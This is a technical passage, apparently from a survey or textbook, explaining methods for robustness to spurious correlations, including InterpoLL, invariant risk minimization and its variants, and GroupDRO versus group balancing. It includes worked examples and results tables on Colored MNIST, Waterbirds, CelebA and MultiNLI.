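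A toxicity dataset might contain many harmless comments with the word "male" and few with "female". InterpoLL mixes some of the features of a harmless comment about women into the features of a harmless comment about men, so the word "male" becomes a weaker sign that a comment is harmless.

One test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. In the training data, the answer is usually "yes" for pairs that share many words. HANS is a test set in which this shortcut fails. The following table compares InterpoLL with the other mixing methods. The CivilComments figures are accuracy on minority examples.

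| Method | MNLI, ordinary test | HANS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| MixUp | 84.7% | 69.3% | 66.9% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 73.9% |

MixUp gained seven points on HANS, a better result than on Colored MNIST or Waterbirds. InterpoLL gained 13 points and lost almost no accuracy on the ordinary test. On GLUE-X, a collection of language tasks with text from new domains, InterpoLL raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.4%, while MixUp's average was 69.4%. InterpoLL also improved HANS accuracy in larger models, including one with about 3 billion parameters, which rose from 78.9% to 84.5%.

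InterpoLL shows the network the features of minority examples more often, so resampling could explain part of its success too. But JTT, which gives more weight to misclassified examples without blending them, reached 71.8% on HANS, nearly four points less than InterpoLL. This suggests that resampling doesn't explain all of InterpoLL's success. The direction of the blending also matters, since accuracy on the minority fell when Korakakis and colleagues added majority features to minority examples instead.

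InterpoLL depends on the weak model misclassifying the minority examples, where the shortcut fails. In datasets where these examples are known, small auxiliary models found about 95% of them. If a shortcut holds for every training example, InterpoLL has no exceptions to blend in. Even where the method works, the shortcut remains in the model's features. Korakakis and colleagues measured how easily one could extract three shortcuts from those features (higher values mean easier). For word overlap, InterpoLL scored 2.7 and ERM 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

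## How does IRM look for a predictor that holds in every domain, and when does it miss?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses domain labels to find cues whose link with the class stays the same across domains. In Colored MNIST, this is true of shape but not colour. IRM keeps the domains separate during training and requires one classifier to be the best possible in each of them.

### One classifier for all domains

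Suppose the featurizer $\phi$ is fixed. A developer could then train a separate classifier on the features from each domain, and these classifiers would usually differ. IRM looks for features for which they come out the same. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

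where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training domains. The sum is the ordinary training loss. The constraint means that no other classifier $\bar w$ would do better with these features in any training domain. The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for a single choice of features already means solving one training problem per domain.

For the usual loss functions, the constraint requires images with the same feature value to have the same average label in every domain. A feature for green pasture violates this if pasture is a stronger sign of a cow in one country than in another. Features without any information also satisfy the constraint. If $\phi$ outputs 0 for every image, all classifiers perform equally well within each domain, and only the training loss penalizes this solution.

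### IRMv1 and its gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that ordinary training software can handle. They first tried measuring the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each domain, but this worked poorly. As the network shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier for each domain gives it an ever larger weight to compensate, so the distance doesn't shrink smoothly to zero as the feature disappears.

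They used the gradient of the loss instead. If $w$ is the best classifier for a domain, a slight change to it can't lower the loss there, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero. They also fixed $w$ at the number 1 and let $\phi$ output the logit directly. Otherwise a network could reduce the penalty by making its features tiny and its classifier weights huge, without changing a single prediction. The result is IRMv1, the version that people use in practice:

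$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\left[R^e(\phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\cdot\phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The derivative in the second term measures how multiplying all the network's logits by a number slightly above 1 would change the loss in domain $e$. It is positive if the network is too confident in that domain and negative if it is not confident enough. Since $w$ stays at 1, training changes only $\phi$. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and at $\lambda = 0$ IRMv1 is the same as ERM.

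### The penalty on Colored MNIST

A logit is the logarithm of the odds that a model gives to a class. The best logit for a cue that agrees with the label in a share $p$ of cases is $\ln(p/(1-p))$:

| Cue | First training domain | Second training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 |
| Shape | ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 | ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 |

No single logit for colour is best in both domains. Take a rule that outputs $b$ for one colour and $-b$ for the other. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative in the penalty works out as

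$$b\,(\sigma(b)-p),\qquad \sigma(b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}$$

where $\sigma(b)$ is the probability that corresponds to a logit of $b$. ERM on the pooled data would choose $b = \ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$, which corresponds to 85%. This is five percentage points too confident in the first domain and five points too cautious in the second. The derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. For shape, a logit of 1.10 makes the derivative zero in both domains.

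The colour rule has the lower training loss, 0.85 against 1.12 when summed over the two domains, so the shape rule has the lower total only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. A network can also combine the cues. At any finite $\lambda$, the best combination still gives colour a little weight, because using colour very slightly lowers the loss by more than it raises the squared penalty.

The IRM network of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 70.8% accuracy in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, where their ERM network scored 17.1%. A model that uses only shape can reach 75%. The result shows that training with the penalty can produce a network that mostly ignores colour. It doesn't show that a developer would find such a network without test-domain data, because IRM's settings were chosen partly by their accuracy in the test domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*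 (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports this about the original experiment.

### How many training domains IRM needs

With only a few training domains, a combination of shortcuts can look stable by coincidence. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out when this happens. In its model, invariant features have the same relationship with the label in every domain, while the relationship for environmental features varies. Each feature is normally distributed, with opposite means for the two classes. The paper assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

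Suppose grass and blue sky are two independent environmental features, each with a variance of 1. In the first training domain their averages for cows are 2 and 1, and in the second they are 1 and 2. For camels the signs are reversed. The best weight for each feature differs between the domains. But the sum of the two features averages 3 for cows in both domains and has a variance of 2, so its best weight is 2 × 3 / 2 = 3 in both. The sum satisfies IRM's constraint and lowers the training loss, so IRM uses it. The model then fails on cows on bare ground under a grey sky. A third training domain, with averages of 2 and 2, would rule out the sum.

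Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear models, IRM's best solution ignores the environmental features if and only if there are more training domains than environmental features. With fewer domains, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor, provided those features are informative enough. By this count, Colored MNIST is easy because it has two training domains and one shortcut. PACS is harder because it has only three training domains, and photographs differ from sketches in far more than two ways.

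For nonlinear models such as neural networks, more domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a ball around the centre of each training domain in the space of environmental features, large enough to hold nearly all of that domain's examples. They then construct a network that uses only invariant features inside the balls and makes the same predictions as ERM outside them. Only training examples outside the balls add to the penalty, and with 100 environmental features and balls of a suitable size, these are fewer than four in a million.

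A new domain that is moderately far from the training domains lies almost entirely outside the balls, so the network does no better there than ERM. If the environmental features now point strongly to the wrong class, it gets almost every image wrong. The proof shows that such a network exists and scores almost the same on the IRM objective as a good one, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap, so that a network can tell which domain an image comes from. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the domains overlap because red and green occur in all of them. IRM therefore seems better suited to correlation shift than to diversity shift.

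### Predictors with no penalty that still use the shortcut

Kamath and colleagues found another failure that occurs with a single shortcut and any number of training domains. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, shape and colour, with labels of +1 and −1 and a squared-error loss. With the original percentages, IRM with a linear classifier (the assumption behind IRMv1) learns the shape rule. They then made shape agree with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, and colour agree 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other.

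With an unrestricted classifier, IRM again learns the shape rule, with outputs of 0.8 and −0.8. With a linear classifier, the best solution gives the outputs in this table. The average labels follow from the percentages. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Cues | Output | Average label, first training domain | Average label, second training domain | Average label, test domain |
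|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both point to +1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Shape points to +1, colour to −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

For each output, the average label differs between the training domains, so the predictor is not invariant. But the penalty depends on only one number per domain, which indicates whether scaling all the outputs up or down would lower the loss. Here the outputs are slightly too high when the cues agree and too low when they conflict, and the two errors cancel in both domains. So the penalty is zero, and the training loss is lower than that of the shape rule.

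This predictor has a loss of 0.38 in the test domain, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape rule. All three still follow shape when the cues conflict, so each is right 90% of the time. The harm is in their confidence, which accuracy does not measure. More training domains would not help if colour agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in each. A larger $\lambda$ makes the predictor worse, because its reliance on colour grows steadily as $\lambda$ increases from 0.

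The failure was milder in real networks trained on coloured digits. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM in test loss with the original percentages and roughly matched it with the new ones. When Kamath and colleagues used a network that processes colour separately from the grey image, which is closer to the two-bit problem, IRMv1 did worse by comparison.

Even IRM with an unrestricted classifier can learn a poor predictor when two cues are invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe two weak cues that are equally reliable in every domain, but the second is absent more often in some domains than in others. If the second cue is common in the training domains, IRM relies on it because it gives the lower training loss. In a domain where that cue is rare, the first would have worked better.

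### Memorization and the choice of penalty weight

IRMv1 calculates its penalty on the training data, so a network that memorizes these data can make the penalty vanish. Let $m$ again be the label times the logit. Each example contributes $-m/(1+e^m)$ to the derivative for its domain, which is −0.27 at $m = 1$, −0.015 at $m = 6$ and −0.0005 at $m = 10$. A network that classifies every training image correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no penalty in any domain, whichever cues it uses.

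Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that invariance would especially help large networks, which tend to prefer simple spurious cues. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) warn in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that spare capacity may instead let a network satisfy IRM's penalty without becoming more robust.

If $\lambda$ is too large, however, the network may learn nothing. A network that outputs 0 for every image also has no penalty. In Colored MNIST, moving from zero outputs to the shape rule lowers the summed loss from 1.39 to 1.12, but the logits pass through intermediate values where the penalty is high. At a shape logit of 0.5, the squared derivatives add up to 0.008, so with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the penalty is 8, about 30 times the possible reduction in loss.

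In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya report that IRMv1 often made their networks output zero, even when they switched on the penalty only late in training. In a small linear problem, the result depended on the starting weights, and most runs missed the invariant solution.

Sampling noise makes $\lambda$ even harder to choose. Kamath and colleagues took three training domains in which the exact constraint leads to the shape rule. When they changed the percentages by up to half a point, as random sampling might, only the zero predictor satisfied the constraint. So $\lambda$ must be large enough to discourage the use of colour but small enough to allow for chance differences in how well shape predicts the label. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

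Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, offer a theory of how different penalties behave as $\lambda$ grows. They write a model's weight on a cue as the product of two trainable numbers, $\beta = w\theta$, like a tiny two-layer network. When both numbers are small, some penalties grow with their square and others with their fourth power. In a simplified model that contains both types, training ends at

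$$|\beta^\star| = \frac{\left[\,|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\,\right]_+}{c+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the cue's link with the label, $\gamma$ is its sensitivity to the domain, $\mu$ is the weight decay, and $c$ is the curvature of the loss. $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the weights of the square and fourth-power penalties, and the plus sign turns negative values into 0. With $a = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $c = \gamma = 1$, the cue has a weight of 0.4 without either penalty. A square penalty removes the cue completely at $\lambda_2 = 2.4$. A fourth-power penalty of $\lambda_4 = 9$ leaves a weight of 0.04, and no finite $\lambda_4$ reduces it to 0.

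IRM's penalty is mainly a fourth-power one, with further terms of opposite signs that matter at larger weights. The theory therefore predicts that the effect of raising $\lambda$ may reverse and that sharp drops may occur when $\lambda$ is large. Wang and colleagues found such reversals in tests on artificial data, with both a linear model and small neural networks. With the linear model, the penalties also damaged useful cues earlier with 256 examples per domain than with 8,192.

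### Repairs

Huh and Baidya tried two repairs. The first is a better optimizer, the augmented Lagrangian method. It keeps a running total of how far each constraint is from being satisfied and penalizes persistent violations more heavily, so it can work with a moderate penalty weight of around 10.

The second, MRI-v1, changes the constraint to require that the average of label times output be the same in every domain. In Colored MNIST, with cues and labels coded as +1 and −1, a model that gives shape a weight $s$ and colour a weight $k$ has an average of $0.5s + 0.6k$ in the first training domain and $0.5s + 0.8k$ in the second. These are equal only if $k = 0$, so the constraint makes the model ignore colour. It does the same with the percentages for which Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 fails.

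The table shows test-domain results for two versions of Colored MNIST. In the second version, which is harder to judge, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. The last row shows a network trained on data without the spurious correlation.

| Method | Original version, accuracy | Original version, loss | Second version, accuracy | Second version, loss |
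|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 1.44 | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, ordinary penalty | 23% | 0.69 | 52% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 66% | 0.69 | 91% | 0.47 |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 65% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.29 |
| ERM without the shortcut | 74% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.24 |

A loss of 0.69 with the ordinary penalty is the loss of a network that always outputs 0. The better optimizer raises IRMv1's accuracy to MRI-v1's level, but in the second version IRMv1's loss is still much higher. This fits Kamath and colleagues' finding that colour can distort the network's confidence without changing its choice of class.

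MRI-v1 is stricter than IRM because it requires class proportions and the distribution of the invariant features to be the same in every domain. Colored MNIST meets this requirement by design, but data from different hospitals often doesn't. Both methods also need domains that overlap. Neither did much better than ERM on VLCS.

Information-bottleneck IRM (IB-IRM) adds a preference for simple features. Among the invariant predictors with a low enough training loss, it chooses the one whose features have the least entropy, and so carry the least information about the image. This can remove a shortcut that repeats the invariant features with added noise. But a shortcut can also be the simpler cue, as *Counterfactual Supervision-Based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2023) shows with a small example.

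In this example, the invariant feature takes six values with equal probability, so it carries 2.6 bits of information. The shortcut takes two values in each training domain, one per class, so it carries 1 bit. Because the shortcut also predicts the label perfectly in both training domains and carries less information, IB-IRM selects it. When the shortcut's sign flips at test time, every prediction is wrong. IRM can fail in the same way.

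Deng and Jia propose a repair that needs a small amount of human help. It finds the simplest features that predict the label, then creates two artificial examples that differ only in these features, which are set to opposite extremes. If a person gives both examples the same label, the features are a shortcut, and the method removes them and starts again. Deng and Jia prove that this works in the linear case, even with one training domain. The method requires that a person can recognize the class in an artificial example.

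Other methods penalize differences in loss between domains. The best known is V-REx, which adds the variance of these losses to the training objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their negative results extend to V-REx. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can also reduce the variance by getting worse in the domains where it was doing well.

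Suppose the losses in two domains are 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.4 and their variance is 0.04. If the lower loss rises to 0.3, the average increases to 0.45, but the variance drops to 0.0225. With a penalty weight above about 3, this change lowers the objective. The paper's remedy, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses the domain with the most reliable labels as a fixed reference. The penalty then moves the other domain's loss towards the reference loss without raising the reference loss.

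### Tests on shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 in 2026 under conditions that avoid several of these problems. They trained only a linear layer on top of a language model's fixed features, so the network had little room to memorize. The tasks were to judge whether book reviews are helpful, sort news by topic and tell thrillers from romances. In each task they created a shortcut in three ways, for instance by inserting a word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. At test time, the shortcut always indicated the wrong label.

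IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For book reviews with an inserted word, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data that resembled the training data, IRMv1 scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM, as expected of a model that stops using a useful cue. If the shortcut is equally strong in every training domain, IRMv1 cannot detect it and behaves like ERM. Even a small difference in strength often helped, and larger differences tended to help more.

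They also tested a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. They sampled the training domains so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% and 80% of cases, then reversed the correlation at test time. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. The hardest pair was attorney and paralegal, where accuracy was 8.4% with ERM and 47.1% with IRMv1, slightly below chance.

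A third test added actors' names to film reviews to signal positive or negative sentiment. With $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 was about as accurate as ERM overall, at 74.5% against 73.9%. With $\lambda = 100$, IRMv1's accuracy on reviews with a misleading name was 67.1%, compared with 57.4% for ERM, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcut and built the domains so that its strength varied. Naturally occurring domains may not reveal the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study of MNLI by Dranker and colleagues, in which IRM helped little when the domains were genres of text, and more when the domains differed in the strength of a known bias.

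## How does GroupDRO protect the worst group, and why does the choice of groups decide the result?

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) trains a model to lower its loss on the group of training examples where that loss is highest. A model that relies on a shortcut has a high loss on examples where the shortcut fails. GroupDRO can therefore discourage the shortcut if those examples form their own group. If they are scattered among larger groups where the shortcut mostly works, the model keeps using the shortcut.

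### Minimizing the largest group loss

Let $R_g(f)$ be the average loss of the model $f$ on group $g$. ERM minimizes the average over all examples, so a small group hardly counts. GroupDRO minimizes the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ R_g(f)$$

On Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images show a bird on the unusual background. Suppose one model uses the background and has a loss of 0.1 on the typical images and 3.0 on the unusual ones, while another uses the bird and has a loss of 0.3 in every group. The background model has the lower average loss (0.245 versus 0.3), so ERM favours it. GroupDRO favours the bird model because its largest group loss is only 0.3, compared with 3.0 for the background model.

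Sagawa and colleagues also write the objective as a worst case over mixtures of the groups:

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,R_g(f),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The two forms are equivalent, because a weighted average of the group losses is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The second form shows that GroupDRO protects against any change in the proportions of the groups between training and test, as long as the examples within each group still come from the same distribution.

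### How the group weights change during training

Training on only the worst group at each step can be unstable, because the worst group may keep changing. Sagawa and colleagues instead give every group a weight $q_g$ and adjust the weights gradually. One step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size.
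3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network on the example, with the size of the update multiplied by the group's new weight.

In practice, each step uses a batch of examples and can update several groups at once. For example, if two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, a step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.5 × $e^{0.2}$ = 0.61 and 0.5 × $e^{1.0}$ = 1.36. Dividing by their sum gives 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stay the same, a second step gives 0.17 and 0.83. With a step size of 0.1, the first step would give only 0.48 and 0.52.

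As the network improves on the group with the higher loss, the group weights change more slowly, and they stop changing when the two losses are equal. Sagawa and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the best solution for convex losses, where every local minimum is a global one. Neural network losses aren't convex, but the method still worked in their experiments and added less than 5% to training time.

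### Why GroupDRO needs regularization

Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI (MNLI). They divided CelebA into four groups by hair colour and gender, with blond men as the smallest group. For MultiNLI, they used negation words as the shortcut instead of word overlap. A second sentence that contains a word such as "never" often contradicts the first. They formed six groups from the three possible answers, each with and without such words.

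They trained each network in up to three ways: until it fitted the training data, with much stronger weight decay, and with early stopping after a few passes through the data. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | Average, ERM | Average, GroupDRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
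| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, GroupDRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. Both methods produced networks that classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. When the loss is close to zero in every group, so are the average that ERM minimizes and the maximum that GroupDRO minimizes, which leaves GroupDRO little to improve. The network has memorized the blond men in the training set but still misclassifies new ones. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO still beat ERM by 17 points, but it stayed well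 below the results with regularization.

Strong weight decay prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it must do worse on some of them. On Waterbirds, the ERM network then classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group correctly, while the GroupDRO network classified 97.5% correctly. Regularization alone made the shortcut problem worse, and it helped only when combined with GroupDRO. Early stopping had a similar effect when training on the image data ended after one pass, instead of the standard 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. For the language model on MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help, but stopping after three passes instead of 20 did.

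Memorization still lowers test accuracy more in small groups than in large ones. In the Waterbirds network with strong weight decay, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group and 1.0 point below in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a setting. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point. With $C = 4$, accuracy on Waterbirds improved in the small groups but fell in the large ones.

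In a final comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the settings of each method by worst-group accuracy on validation data. GroupDRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. These results were 28, 41 and 11 points higher than ERM's, which corresponds to the gain of 10 to 40 points they report as their main result.

### Groups that separate out the exceptions

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI all have groups that combine the class with the shortcut. Anyone who divides Colored MNIST in the same way, by class and colour, gets four groups. In two of them the colour rule is always right, and in the other two it is always wrong. If the groups are the two training domains instead, each one mixes images that fit the colour rule with images that contradict it. The lowest group accuracy of each rule then looks very different:

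| Rule | Groups by class and colour | Groups by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 0% | 80% |

GroupDRO should therefore learn shape when the groups are defined by class and colour, and colour when they are defined by domain. For groups defined by class and colour, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% with GroupDRO and 3.4% with ERM.

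The groups don't have to match the shortcut exactly. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four attributes that had little to do with the shortcut, such as glasses and smiling. Together with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. GroupDRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ERM.

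### What goes wrong when the groups are domains

GroupDRO uses losses rather than accuracies, but the result on Colored MNIST is the same. In the domain where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, the best colour rule has a loss of 0.50 and the best shape rule 0.56. The colour rule's loss is even lower in the domain with 90% agreement, so its largest domain loss is 0.50, which is below the shape rule's.

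A network can also combine the two cues. Its loss is then highest in the 80% domain, so GroupDRO puts all the weight there, which is the same as ordinary training on that domain alone. In that domain, colour is right and shape is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, while shape is right and colour is wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Colour is therefore right in 57% of the conflicts, so the network follows colour and gets 10% accuracy in the test domain.

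Dividing each domain by class wouldn't help, because colour would still give the right answer for 80% of the class 0 digits in the 80% domain. Grouping by class and domain works only if the domain itself is the shortcut and the training data includes examples where that shortcut fails. If each class comes from only one domain, the groups that would contain those examples are empty.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument. Under mild conditions, the solution that minimizes the largest domain loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the domain losses, where small changes to the model don't lower that average to first order. They conclude that minimizing the largest domain loss can't find an invariant cue that ERM would miss, because reweighting the domains doesn't remove a shortcut that works in all of them.

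GroupDRO covers only mixtures of the training domains, a limit that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) describes geometrically. In any mixture of the two Colored MNIST training domains, colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. Reaching the test domain's 10% would require a weight of 8 on the 80% domain and −7 on the 90% domain, since 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. The paper's MM-REx method therefore allows negative weights. A negative weight rewards a higher loss in the easier domain, which pushes the losses towards equality and reduces the advantage of using colour. V-REx is a simpler version of MM-REx.

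Experiments with domains as groups match the calculation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that GroupDRO and ERM both scored 10.0% when the domain with reversed colours was the test domain. *SAND-mask* (2021) reports that GroupDRO scored 36.8%, still worse than guessing, even when researchers could use test-domain data to choose the final model. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) used a different network and reports 27.3% for GroupDRO and 27.9% for ERM, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on grey digits.

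In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) searched across possible test domains for the link between colour and label that gave each trained network its highest error. This error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for GroupDRO and 65% for IRM, compared with 25% for a network trained on grey digits.

Their own method also minimizes the largest error over a set of domains, but it creates the domains itself. It finds the domain in which the current classifier would do worst, adds data from that domain to the training set, and trains again. On Colored MNIST, one created domain linked green almost perfectly with class 1, and the next linked red with class 1. No rule based on colour can do well in both, so the classifier learned shape, and its worst-case error fell to about 25%. The same objective had failed with the original domains because they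 were less varied. But the method needs a causal diagram in which only the colouring can change, so someone must already suspect colour, just as they must when choosing group labels.

Domains can also differ in difficulty. If one hospital's diagnoses contain many errors, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, and GroupDRO keeps adding weight to that hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues mention subtracting a baseline from each domain's loss as a remedy, but somebody has to choose the baselines.

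Uneven difficulty may partly explain why GroupDRO did worse than ERM on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs in which each automatic camera is a domain. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* compared methods trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. GroupDRO had an average loss of 1.73, compared with 1.31 for ERM. Although GroupDRO is designed to protect the worst training domain, its loss on the worst test camera was also slightly higher, at 5.54 against 5.25.

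### Does balancing the groups work as well?

If the groups are well chosen, a developer may not need GroupDRO's changing weights. A simpler approach is to balance the groups, either by sampling each one equally often (reweighting) or by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest (subsampling).

Sagawa and colleagues compared GroupDRO with reweighting. Reweighting's worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points lower than GroupDRO's on Waterbirds and 5.6 points lower on CelebA. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, which was lower than ERM's. The researchers suspect that reweighting overemphasized the rarest group in MultiNLI.

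In theory, training with fixed group weights can also miss the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.6 on both of two groups, while two specialized models each have a loss of 0 on a different group and 1 on the other. With equal weights, both specialized models have an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than 0.6, and with unequal weights one of them has an even lower average. The first model is best only when models are compared by their largest group loss, which is 0.6 for the first model and 1 for the specialized ones. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample and prove that it can't arise with convex losses.

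In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues argue that balancing is still enough for most of the usual datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
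|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| GroupDRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Outside MultiNLI, the differences between GroupDRO and the two ways of balancing groups could be due to chance. Subsampling performed this well with very little data. On Waterbirds, it keeps 56 images from each group, or 224 of 4,795. Each pass through the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for GroupDRO. ERM did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, probably because the search over settings was wider, so part of GroupDRO's original advantage may have come from comparison with a poorly tuned ERM.

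On MultiNLI, GroupDRO beat the next-best method by 8.4 points. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the training examples, so a network must also learn other cues. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic here. Subsampling would keep only 9,126 of 206,175 examples, and losing that much data outweighs the benefit of removing a mild shortcut. GroupDRO can give rare groups more weight without discarding other examples.

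Subsampling depends less on regularization than GroupDRO or reweighting does. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with subsampling, 10.3 with GroupDRO and 12 with group reweighting. This agrees with the earlier explanation of memorization. Once a network fits every example, reweighting the examples has little effect, while removing some changes what it has to fit.

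Group labels mattered most for choosing the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points with GroupDRO and 15.6 with ERM. A developer without group labels would have to infer them or find another criterion. Waterbirds makes this choice easier than it would be in practice, because its validation set splits each class equally between land and water backgrounds. If it had the same mix as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land.

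Exact balance isn't necessary either. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for 117,649 different mixes of four groups, using normally distributed features. With perfect balance, accuracy averaged over the groups was 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. If many sets of weights work almost equally well, GroupDRO gains little by searching for the best one, which may be why balancing performs about as well on simple datasets.

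GroupDRO remains a common point of comparison. *SAGE* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. It lists 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR, a balancing method that retrains only the last layer of a network. But balancing depends on suitable groups as much as GroupDRO does. For example, the two training domains of Colored MNIST are equally large, so balancing them changes nothing.

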